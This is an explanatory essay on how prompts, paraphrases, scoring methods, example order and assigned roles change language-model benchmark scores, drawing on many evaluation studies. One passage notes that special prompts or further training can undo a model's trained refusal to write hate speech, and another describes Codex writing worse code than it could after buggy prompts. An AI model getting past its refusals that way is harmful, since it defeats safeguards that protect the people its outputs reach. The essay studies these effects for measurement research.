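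Another difficulty is a model that never tries. Ordinary post-training makes a model refuse to write hate speech, but special prompts or a little further training can undo this, so Harding and Sharadin conclude that the capability is still there. If the training worked perfectly and no prompt could make the model try, it would be natural to say that the model can no longer write hate speech, even though it might still succeed if it tried. They suggest adding that the attempt must be available to the model in practice, meaning that it has some real probability of occurring. If a perfect filter blocks the model's output instead, the model keeps the ability and only the whole product lacks it.

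*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the definition based on trying when it explains what such tests measure. In practice, most testers do not check whether the model is trying. They look for a good prompt and count the right answers, so the score depends heavily on which prompts they allow.

### Prompts that contain the answer

Under Branwen's rule, the simplest one, a model knows a fact if some prompt gets the model to state it. This rule credits the model with answers that the prompt supplies, even false ones. Any model that can copy a word will answer "Canberra" to the prompt "Repeat: Canberra" and "Sydney" to "Repeat: Sydney", so the rule would count it as "knowing" that each city is Australia's capital.

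Nobody would use such a prompt on purpose, but an automatic search for good prompts can find one that helps in a less obvious way. In 2021, Zexuan Zhong, Dan Friedman and Danqi Chen tested BERT, a model that fills in blanks in a text, on sentences with a missing word, such as a person's place of birth. Earlier researchers had searched for the wording that made BERT fill in the most blanks correctly. Zhong and colleagues instead used a separate set of facts to adjust the numerical vectors that BERT receives in place of words, without requiring the vectors to match real words. BERT then filled in a further 6.4% of the facts in the test correctly.

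BERT's correct answers do not establish that it knew these facts before the input was optimised, because optimising the input can itself add information about the answers. The researchers showed this by repeating the procedure on networks in which random numbers replaced some or all of the trained weights. Such a network cannot have known the facts, but it still answered some of the questions correctly. For questions of one kind, some answers are much more common than others, and the optimised input made the common answers more likely. If most people in the training examples spoke French, an input that makes "French" likely will also be right about many new people. The input therefore contained useful information about the answers as a group, though not the answer to any particular question.

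Successes that only the trained model achieves are better evidence that it had stored something than those a control network without the knowledge can match, which deserve little credit. This control experiment is harder to run for ordinary written prompts, because a network with random weights cannot process them meaningfully. A tester can still check whether the prompt produces the same popular answer when the question is missing.

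Aman Bhargava and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked how much control a short prompt gives over a model's next token. They borrowed the idea of reachability from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system to a desired state. A token is reachable if some prompt, placed before a given text, makes it the model's most likely next token. With texts from Wikipedia and prompts of at most ten tokens, the true next token was reachable at least 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens that the model had originally rated most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time. In some cases, a short prompt turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely.

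Most of those 75 continuations are wrong or at least odd, so we can infer very little about what the model knows from the fact that a prompt can produce a continuation. A search powerful enough to find a prompt for the right answer could usually have found one for a wrong answer too. A simple control for any optimised prompt would therefore be to search just as hard for a prompt that produces a wrong answer and compare the results.

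### Limits on the prompt

A stricter definition limits what the prompt may contribute. The model counts as knowing a fact if it gives the answer after a short prompt, or after a prompt the tester chose using other questions. This turns Steiner's preference for simple prompts into a rule testers can apply.

Prompt length is a poor limit on its own, since Bhargava and colleagues needed only ten tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different prompts of that length, so a search can fit even a short prompt very closely to one question. Choosing the prompt on other questions is a better limit because the tester has to fix it before seeing the test questions.

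This matters even if every prompt looks harmless. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and guesses blindly on a test of 100 questions with four options each. The tester tries 1,024 prompts, and each produces a new set of random guesses. The number of right answers averages 25, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3, but the best of the 1,024 runs usually gets 39 or 40 right by luck. A tester who reports only that run seems to have found a prompt that brings out hidden ability. On 100 fresh questions, the model will get about 25 right with the same prompt.

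Few people try a thousand prompts by hand, but even with ten, the best blind guesser can expect about 32 right answers. Luck evens out over a longer test, so the best of 1,024 guessers scores roughly 30% on a test of 1,000 questions. The calculation assumes that the prompts produce independent guesses. Prompts that differ by only a few words tend to produce similar answers, which reduces the gain from picking the best one.

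When prompts really differ in quality, the highest-scoring one is usually both better and luckier than average. Testing it on new questions removes the luck and leaves the rest of its advantage, but it doesn't remove everything that Zhong and colleagues found. If C is the right answer to 40% of both the old and the new questions, a prompt that makes the model always answer C will score 40% on both sets. Shuffling the four options would reveal this by bringing the score back to 25%. The new questions therefore have to differ from the old ones in whatever the prompt might have exploited.

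The tester must also decide how often the model has to be right. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and prints random tokens. It will eventually print a correct proof, but it has almost no abilities worth mentioning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for the chance of success on a problem. If the chance is close to zero, the problem counts as practically impossible for the model, and if it reaches a chosen minimum, the model can solve the problem. Between the two thresholds, the model sometimes solves the problem, but not dependably.

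That minimum has no natural value. A user who needs one correct tax calculation may want a 99% success rate, while for instructions on making a dangerous chemical, one success in a thousand may be a concern, as Harding and Sharadin note for harmful capabilities in general. A single question is also weak evidence of a whole skill. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a steady pattern over groups of similar test items, and a single failed item as only an observation, since ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the answer could have caused it.

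The stricter definition can miss knowledge that only an unusual prompt brings out, or that shows only in the model's internal states and never reaches its answers. Averaging over many wordings avoids the choice of a single prompt, but it instead measures how easily the knowledge comes out. A claim about what a model knows is therefore incomplete without a description of what the prompt was allowed to contribute. For example, somebody else can check the claim that a model names the capital in 95% of runs when given a ten-word question whose wording was chosen by testing it on other countries.

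### Why the credit may not divide

Even with a good definition, it may be impossible to say how much of a score is due to training. The following scores are invented. Two models with the same architecture but different training take a mathematics test, first answering immediately and then with room to reason before answering.

| | Immediate answer | Reasoning first | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
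| Model A | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Model B | 45% | 85% | 40 points |
| Advantage of B's training | 5 points | 35 points | |

Model B with reasoning scores 45 points more than model A without it. How those points divide between B's training and the use of reasoning depends on which is changed first. Changing the model first attributes 5 points to training and 40 to configuration, while changing the configuration first attributes 35 to training and 10 to configuration. Both calculations are correct, and nothing in the four scores favours either order. Averaging them gives 20 points to training and 25 to configuration, but this is a convention for dividing the points and doesn't show what caused them.

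The difficulty disappears if the effects of training and configuration add up. If model B had scored 55% with reasoning, its training would have added 5 points and the reasoning 10 points, whichever was counted first. Testing whether a score difference can be divided this way requires at least two models, each run in at least two configurations.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), which discusses attempts to calculate how much of the difference between people comes from their genes and how much from their environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, he wrote, one can count how many bricks each has laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each has built. A test answer is more like the second wall, because neither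 the weights nor the prompt can produce it alone.

Statisticians can calculate shares of the variation, but Lewontin objected that the shares depend on which genes and environments happen to be in the sample. Shares calculated from the table likewise depend on the mix of runs. If half of all runs use each configuration, a standard analysis of variance attributes 32% of the variation in the scores to the model, 50% to the configuration and 18% to their interaction. If nine runs in ten allow reasoning, the model's share rises to 77% and the configuration's falls to 17%, although the four scores and the models are the same. A statement such as "most of the variation in benchmark scores comes from training" is therefore about a particular collection of models and settings.

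Interactions of this kind also occur in real tests. In the comparison by Biderman and colleagues, switching from scoring full answers to scoring letters raised Mistral-7B's score but lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's, so it is meaningless to state the effect of the switch without naming the model. Some interactions depend only on the scale. If one model rises from 10% to 20% and another from 40% to 80%, the gains differ in points, but both scores have doubled. No change of scale can make the effects on Mistral and GPT-NeoX equal, because one score went up and the other went down.

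A tester can still get clear answers to narrower questions, such as how much better one model is than another in a stated configuration, or how much a configuration improves a stated model. Lewontin likewise preferred to chart how each genetic type develops in each environment, which corresponds to publishing the whole table of scores for each model in each configuration.

Anyone who needs a single ranking has to choose which scores to compare, and people disagree about how to choose. HELM, a large public comparison of language models, used the same prompts for all models and deliberately avoided wording tailored to any of them. Harding and Sharadin object that identical conditions are not necessarily fair, because the same configuration can hinder one model more than another, as Firestone says of tests for different species. They would compare each model in the conditions that suit it best,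 as long as it is really attempting the task. For Mistral-7B and GPT-NeoX-20B, identical conditions give a gap of 12 points with one method and 46 with the other, while taking each model's better score gives 34. The 34-point gap is a fair comparison only if the tester has searched equally hard for each model's best configuration and measures the chosen configurations on fresh questions.

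## Experiments that change only the wording and the examples

When a tester runs the same weights on the same questions and changes only the text of the prompt, training cannot explain a change in the score. The cause is either the text or chance, through sampling or small differences between runs. Researchers have run these experiments since GPT-3 appeared, at first with a few prompts per test and more recently with many paraphrases of every question. The results provide measurements for a claim that janus could support only with experience, that a model which fails with one prompt may well succeed with another.

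### Early experiments with GPT-3 and similar models

OpenAI had presented GPT-3 as a model that picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Its score on translation from French into English, for example, rose steeply when the prompt contained examples. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell (2021) tried a prompt with no examples, only the French sentence and a statement that a masterful translator was about to translate it. On the smaller GPT-3 models they tested, this prompt worked about as well as one with ten examples. They concluded that the model could already translate, and that examples often just help it identify the task.

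The order of the examples also affects the score. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022), Yao Lu and colleagues rearranged small sets of solved examples for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders. Some orders brought a model close to the best published results while others left it near chance, and a good order for one model was often a bad one for another. Part of the reason may be that GPT-3 tends to repeat the answer of the last example, as Zhao, Wallace and colleagues had described in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021).

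In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024), Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the prompt's layout, such as capital letters, spaces and the separator between a label and its text. The same model's scores on the best and worst layouts differed by as much as 76 percentage points. Other papers often cite this number, but it is the largest gap in the study, and typical gaps were far smaller. It shows that a trivial feature of the prompt can ruin a score, but not how often this happens.

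### Whether examples teach a task or identify it

Suppose a model classifies film reviews correctly when its prompt includes five solved examples. This ability comes mostly from the weights if the examples only identified the task, but partly from the prompt if the model learned the task from them.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) tested whether models learn a task's rule from the examples in the prompt. It replaced the right answers in the examples with random ones, so that a review full of praise might be labelled "negative". Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a model that needed the examples to learn the rule should have failed. Across twelve models, including GPT-3, scores on classification and multiple-choice tasks fell only slightly, so the models evidently had the rule already. The examples still helped, because they showed the possible answers, the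 kind of text to expect and the layout.

Later work limited this conclusion. Kang Min Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, found that results varied widely around the average, and that wrong labels reduced performance considerably on some tasks. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran a harder test by reversing every label, which gives the model a consistent rule that contradicts its training. Small models mostly kept calling favourable reviews positive. The largest models followed the examples, so their accuracy against the true labels fell below chance. Large models also did better with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", which a model can connect to the reviews only by using the examples.

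In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Jane Pan and colleagues (2023) separated recognising a task from learning it. They used random labels to measure how well a model recognises a task, and abstract labels to measure how well it learns the connection between texts and labels. Recognition appeared even in small models and improved little with size or with more examples, whereas learning improved with both. Examples therefore help a model both recognise a task and learn it, in proportions that depend on the model and the task. Even when a model learns from five examples to write "foo" for favourable reviews, its knowledge of what a favourable review is comes from the weights.

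A tester can apply the same method to any few-shot score on a classification task by randomizing the labels in the examples. If the score stays about the same, the model learned little from the examples.

### How often the wording decides the answer

The early experiments compared whole-test scores. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, instead start from the single question. They define its accessibility as the probability that a model answers it correctly when someone picks a wording at random from those that mean the same. Everything else in the configuration stays fixed. Two measures follow from the accessibility A of each question:

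- Access@k is the probability that at least one of k independently chosen wordings succeeds, or 1 − (1 − A)^k, averaged over the questions.
- Reliable@k is the probability that all k succeed, or A^k, averaged in the same way.

If a model answers a question correctly under 6 of 10 wordings, the question's estimated accessibility is 0.6. If that is the true value, at least one of five independent wordings succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4^5, or about 0.99, and all five succeed with probability 0.6^5, or about 0.08.

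Faghih and colleagues count the sets of five different wordings that can be chosen from the ten, rather than putting 0.6 straight into the formulas, because 0.6 is only an estimate. All 252 sets include at least one success, since only four wordings failed, and 6 sets contain only successes. The question therefore gets 1 for at least one success and 0.02 for all successes. These values look extreme for one question, but the method has no systematic error over many questions.

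The measures resemble pass@k, except that pass@k repeats one prompt and relies on random sampling to vary the answers. They also distinguish between models with the same average score. Suppose one model has an accessibility of 0.6 on every question in a test, while another always answers the same 60% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest, so both average 60%. With five wordings per question, the first model gets at least one right answer on 99% of the questions but gets all five right on only 8%. The second model scores 60% on both measures. The first model is better for someone who can check answers and try again, and the second for someone who has to trust every answer.

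Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase the questions in six benchmarks. They discarded near-copies and kept a paraphrase only if two other language models and a program that checks whether sentences imply each other all classified it as having the same meaning as the original. Human annotators agreed with this procedure on 97% to 98% of the 1,072 pairs they checked. Each remaining question had at least five wordings, typically seven to ten, and every model tested answered all of them at temperature 0.

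| Benchmark | Number of questions | Right with the original wording | Right with every wording | Right with at least one | Outcome depends on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 618 | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 471 | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 902 | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
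| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 106 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 634 | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| BFCL (calls to software tools) | 600 | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |

The percentages are medians over the models, so the last column is not exactly the difference between the two before it. Testing more wordings could only increase the share of questions that depend on the wording, because one wording with a different result puts a question in that group.

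Most of the 21 models are small. Fifteen have public weights, and 11 of those have 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or fewer. The largest of the 15 has 32 billion. The other six are OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4-Mini. The comparison in the table leaves out reasoning modes. None of the 21 was among the strongest models of 2026, so the percentages do not apply to those.

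For the models it covers, the study shows how far to trust a single failure. Of the GSM8K questions it failed in the original wording, the median model answered 64% correctly under at least one paraphrase, but only 28% under a majority of wordings. The two figures were 56% and 13% on TruthfulQA, and 35% and 9% on BFCL. On all three tests, a failure therefore usually reflected how the model did on that question across wordings, although on GSM8K some other wording would probably have worked.

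The median model also failed on at least one paraphrase of some questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. This happened for 18% of those questions on GSM8K and 65% on TruthfulQA.

On SimpleQA, the median model failed more than nine in ten questions under all seven wordings. The models likely lack the obscure facts being tested, since one would expect a model that had stored them to answer correctly under at least some of the wordings. But the wordings are all paraphrases of a plain question, so they may all fail for the same reason. They also contain no examples, hints or requests for reasoning, so this result covers a much smaller set of prompts than janus had in mind.

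On multiple-choice tests, guessing inflates the column for at least one success, just as it inflates pass@k. Seven independent random guesses among four options include a correct one about 87% of the time, which is also the median figure on MMLU. All seven are correct only about once in 16,000 questions, so consistent success is much better evidence of knowledge, provided that the tester also shuffles the options to detect a model that always answers C.

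#### Paraphrases compared with repeated runs

Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers per wording at temperature 0.7, to separate the effect of wording from chance in the sampling. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same wording. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, the rates on TruthfulQA were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. The exception was a model that answered only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

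Using a different wording for each of five attempts, instead of repeating one wording, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Repeating a single prompt therefore makes a model look less capable and more reliable than it is for people who phrase their requests in their own way.

Some noise remains even at temperature 0. When the researchers reran four models on GSM8K with identical settings, 1.2% to 2.3% of the outcomes changed. Since each question has several wordings, these changes shifted the measured accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions.

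#### Models that change places

Among 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders in 53% of cases. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because some reversals between models with similar averages follow from arithmetic. With two wordings, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average, so if two models have the same average, the one with the higher Access@2 must have a Reliable@2 that is lower by the same amount.

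The size of the reversals is more informative. In 11 of the 118 pairs, both gaps exceeded two points. The largest reversal was between two 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama with almost identical average accuracy on MMLU. Llama 3 scored 10.0 points higher than Llama 3.1 when a model had to answer correctly under all five wordings, and 9.3 points lower when one was enough. This difference would matter to a buyer, who could not see it in either model's ordinary score.

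#### Switching on reasoning

Qwen3 models can use the same weights to answer directly or to write out reasoning first. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning off and then on. The next table gives the averages.

| Benchmark | Right with the original wording | Right with every wording | Right with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 39.5% → 54.0% | 13.7% → 23.9% | 69.7% → 80.0% |
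| GSM8K | 89.6% → 92.9% | 70.5% → 78.3% | 96.4% → 97.4% |
| MATH-500 | 84.4% → 93.7% | 65.7% → 77.2% | 92.9% → 97.6% |
| MMLU | 70.1% → 67.1% | 51.6% → 40.6% | 86.3% → 89.5% |
| BFCL | 70.6% → 74.9% | 51.4% → 55.2% | 80.9% → 87.5% |

On four benchmarks, reasoning made answers more accurate and more consistent. On MMLU, the ordinary score fell by only three points, but accessibility rose for 25% of the questions and fell for 32%. The models could reach slightly more right answers than before, but their answers depended more on how they were asked. The largest model lost 7.1 points of accuracy and 23.2 points of consistent success.

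Rerunning GSM8K with nothing else changed shifts the accessibility of up to about a tenth of the questions, so some of the movement on MMLU is probably noise. But noise would not explain why consistent success fell for all six model sizes. These six models share a developer and a training method, so other reasoning models may behave differently.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

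Rewording a prompt can change the form of an answer without changing its content, and a rigid scoring method will then mark the answer wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, which varied the instructions and details such as whether letters or numbers marked the options. They compared the usual automatic scoring, which for multiple-choice questions meant comparing the probabilities of the options, with scoring by a second language model that judged the written reply.

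On ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions, the probability method gave Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, scores between 25% and 90% depending on the template. Blind guessing would score 25%. With the judge, the same model averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point across templates. The judge's rankings of four open models were also more consistent. The average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the same order every time, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.15 to only 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions.

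For multiple-choice questions, only the judge marks a written reply. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the probability method fails with some templates than that a scorer misread good answers. On MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, the automatic rules and the judge both marked written answers, and the rules recognised different ways of writing the same expression. The two gave equally stable results, so a careful rule can do as well as a judge.

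Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, with one model for each. They report that correctness barely varies with the template. Yet even with human marking, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on only 73% of the questions, and on only 52% for GPQA Diamond. The averages stayed stable because changes in both directions largely cancelled out. The study removes most of the evidence that templates change overall scores, but the kind of variation that Faghih and colleagues measured remains.

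A tester who replaces rules with judges has to choose the judge. The choice hardly mattered on ARC-Challenge, where judges from Google and OpenAI gave nearly the same results. It matters more when the verdict is debatable. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge whether chatbot replies to hazardous requests were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements between judges over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%.

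### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

Epoch AI's runs of gpt-oss suggested that reasoning models depend less on the prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) give some support for this in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*. They tested four alternatives to the standard prompts from HELM, the public comparison of language models, on six models and seven benchmarks. One alternative kept HELM's instruction but changed the template, and another added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The other two used questions from outside the test to search automatically for good instructions or examples.

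With the best alternative for each model, the average score of o3 Mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose by 2.3 points. The other five models gained between 4.8 and 12.6 points, and the smallest model gained the most. These figures are slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of four results on the test itself.

Most of the improvement came from asking for step-by-step reasoning rather than from other changes in wording. Averaged over all models and tests, models scored 60.5% with the standard prompt, 61.4% with the new template, and 66.2% with the template and step-by-step reasoning. The automatic searches added almost nothing further. o3 Mini already reasons before it answers, which would explain its small gain even if it is no less sensitive to wording than other models. It was the only reasoning model in the study, and its scores were not always stable. On GPQA, it scored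 57.6% with HELM's prompt and 66.6% with the same instruction in the new template.

The alternative prompts changed the order of the models on five of the seven benchmarks. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt, but Claude led 35.3% to 34.7% when each model was given its best prompt. Much of the original gap came from letting only one model reason.

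Automatic prompt searches do not always help. Faghih and colleagues tested one of the same search methods and a newer one on five models. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 49.0% to 56.7%. On GSM8K, where the models already scored 92.2%, accuracy fell to 89.6%, and 18% of the questions became less accessible.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested larger and newer models in *Brittlebench*, and they doubt that sensitivity is disappearing. They altered questions without changing the right answer, by adding typing errors, splitting words, putting quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, adding irrelevant context, or paraphrasing. They recorded the most harmful alteration of each kind on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst change to individual words lowered scores by 6.5 points on average, and the worst paraphrase lowered them by 0.4. For GPT-5,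 the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points. Paraphrases did not lower scores for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but extra characters around the prompt lowered them by 21.6 points.

Typing errors also make a question harder to read, for people as well as models, so a loss from damaged text is not quite the same as dependence on an arbitrary choice of words. Claude's tiny loss from paraphrases fits the view that strong models handle ordinary rewording well. GPT-5's result is less clear because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. When they had Claude reason step by step under three kinds of damage to the words, it made fewer errors overall, but the average loss from the damage shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

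How much wording still affects the strongest models therefore depends on the kind of change. Extra characters and harmless paraphrases lower Claude's scores only slightly, while careless typing still lowers both frontier models' scores by several points.

### Dividing the variation among questions, prompts and models

Several studies estimate how much of the variation in results comes from the prompt, and their estimates range from less than 3% to about half. The studies differ mainly in which factors they let vary.

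For each model, Romanou and colleagues mark the answer to each question right or wrong under each alteration of the text, then split the total variance into differences between questions and differences within the same question. A question with accessibility A contributes A(1 − A) to the within-question part, which is 0.24 for an accessibility of 0.6 and zero for a question whose outcome never changes. This part made up about half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each condition only once, so these shares include random changes between runs and are upper limits for the effect of the text.

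Messing breaks down the variance in the average MMLU score, using 200 questions, three models and four prompt templates. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance, differences between models for 6.7%, and the tendency of different models to fail different questions for 10.5%. All prompt effects together accounted for 2.7%. The average score ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the templates.

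Both results can hold for the same model. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model might always answer 600 correctly, always fail 100, and have an even chance on each of the other 300 whenever the wording changes. Its average score would be 75%, and the wording would account for 40% of the variance in single answers (0.075 of 0.1875). But gains and losses on the 300 unstable questions would mostly cancel, so the overall score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.9 percentage points. The model would look robust if judged by its average score, even though a user who asked one of the 300 questions would find it unreliable.

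The cancellation works only if the wording affects different questions in different directions. Messing's fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran past the length limit before giving an answer. He excluded it because it broke the required answer format, but counting the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. One bad template in five can reverse the conclusion, so a variance share depends on the prompts in the sample, much as Lewontin said of genes and environments. The 6.7% for models likewise depends on the three models tested, and a weak fourth model would have raised it.

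*ReasonBENCH* (2025) shows a similar cancellation across repeated runs. Differences between whole runs explain only about 1% of the variance in reasoning tests, while about a quarter remains unexplained after accounting for the benchmark, the system and the question. Single answers that change from run to run would be part of that unexplained variance.

The effect of wording also depends on what is measured. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) analyses the raw number a model gives to its next token, and finds that the template explains more of the variation than the question does in all but two small models. Scores can still be stable, because a template that ends in "Answer:" can raise the numbers for all four letters without changing their order, so the model still chooses the same option.

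On tasks without an answer key, the prompt can matter nearly as much as the model. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares 12 models and 10 prompts. The model explained 41% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and the prompt explained 36%. Another 12% came from prompts that worked better with some models than with others, and 11% came from differences between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. Testing every model with the same prompt would show only how original each model is with that prompt.

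## Experiments that change the role the model is given

Unlike the paraphrases and layouts compared so far, a role such as "You are a lawyer" or "If you were a two-year-old" changes who is supposed to answer the question. The word "lawyer" contains almost no information about the answer to any particular exam question, so if it raises the score by more than chance, the extra right answers come from the weights. If the argument from configurations is right, the same weights should do better in an expert role and worse in a novice role. The evidence that novice roles lower scores is much stronger than the evidence that expert roles raise them.

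### Base models that continue the mistakes in their prompts

The earliest experiments named no role and left the model to pick up a level of skill from the text. In 2021, Chen and colleagues gave Codex prompts containing subtly buggy code. Codex then wrote worse code than it did after clean prompts, even when it was also instructed to write correct code. The researchers call a system incompetent if it cannot do what its users want, and misaligned if it can but does something else. They classed the extra bugs as misalignment because the clean prompts had shown that Codex could do better.

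*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, traces the result to the training data. Buggy code is likely to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that continues a buggy prompt with more bugs is predicting well. Larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their scores on clean and buggy prompts grew with size. Perhaps larger models match the quality of the existing code more closely. But the gap may also have grown partly because larger models start from higher scores. A model that solves 5% of the problems after a clean prompt can lose at most 5 points, while one that solves 30% can lose 30.

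Bugs in a prompt can also ruin a score without the model imitating a careless programmer. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes tests in which four models had to finish a program from its opening lines. When those lines contained a potential bug, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. This task is harder than writing correct code after somebody else's bad code, because the bug stays in the program and the model has to work around it. Often the models' most common continuations did not change when the bug was added, which would be unlikely if the models were imitating a careless programmer.

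A prompt can also raise a score without bringing out any knowledge. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The largest GPT-3 was tested with several prompts, including a "helpful" one that encouraged truthful answers and a "harmful" one that did the reverse. With the helpful prompt, 58% of its answers were truthful, the best result of any model tested. But the scoring counts "No comment" as truthful, and only 21% of the answers were both true and informative. The choice of prompt significantly changed the share of truthful answers but not the share that were also informative. The helpful prompt therefore mostly replaced false statements with uninformative ones, which is useful to a reader but is no evidence that GPT-3 had learned right answers that the other prompts failed to bring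 out.

### A chess model that estimates how good the players are

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked inside chess-playing models to see how a text sets the level of skill, which was not done in the experiments above. He trained two small models on 16 million games that people had played online. The models saw each game only as a string of moves in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. He did not give them the rules, but the larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All of 100 sampled games had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not reciting games from memory.

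Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so a model that predicts moves well should benefit from estimating the players' skill. Karvonen looked for such an estimate with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. The probe used states from the middle of a game to classify White's Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, as below 1550 or above 2050. It was correct 90.5% of the time for the larger model and 69.3% for a network of the same design with random weights, so training had added a good deal of information about skill.

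The probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, Karvonen changed the estimate and measured how well the model played. He averaged the model's internal state over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The result, called the skill vector, is a list of 512 numbers. Adding a small multiple of it to the internal state at every character raises the estimate, and subtracting it lowers the estimate, while the moves in the prompt stay the same. Each version of the model played 5,000 games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. The table gives the win rates, with a draw counted as half a win.

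| Model and start of the game | Estimate unchanged | Estimate raised | Estimate lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger model, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In the last two rows, every game began with 20 random moves, which look like the moves of terrible players. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skilled. The model seems to have continued them at the level it had inferred, and raising that estimate recovered much of the lost strength, increasing the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. This recovery is the most convincing result in the study, because almost any crude disturbance of the internal state could make a model play worse, but it would not produce such an improvement. Random moves also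 produce strange and sometimes losing positions, which may be why the win rate stayed well below 69.6%.

In games from the normal starting position, raising the estimate added only 2.7 points out of a possible 30. Chance would rarely produce a gap that size over 5,000 games, but Karvonen reports the best of several settings, so the true gain may be smaller. He suggests that the model had little room to improve because the players in its training data had an average rating of 1,690, which is above the model's own strength, so with its estimate at that level it was already playing as well as it could.

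Strictly speaking, only the random opening changes the configuration. Adding the vector has the same effect as adjusting some of the model's bias terms, which are part of the weights, but it shows why the configuration mattered.

### Assistants told to be experts, children or strangers

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, gave assistants a role with phrases such as "If you were a high school computer science expert". On the multiple-choice exams of MMLU, the open assistant Vicuna-13B scored higher as an expert in the exam's subject than as an expert in a neighbouring subject, and lower still as an expert in an unrelated field. But every prompt in this comparison contained a role, even the "neutral" ones, which named a student, an average student, a person or an average person. An average student may well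 know less than an assistant with no role. We therefore cannot determine from these results whether the right expert role raised the score above its usual level or the other roles lowered it.

Their largest effect came from changing the age ChatGPT was told to imitate. They asked it to describe 196 kinds of car in about 45 words each. They then removed the names, and an image-recognition program tried to match photographs to the descriptions. The program was right about 4% of the time when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% of the time when it wrote as a twenty-year-old. As a two-year-old, it described different cars in similar words. ChatGPT plainly had the knowledge to do better, but it was also doing what the prompt asked, since listing a car's distinguishing features would have made it a poor imitation of a toddler.

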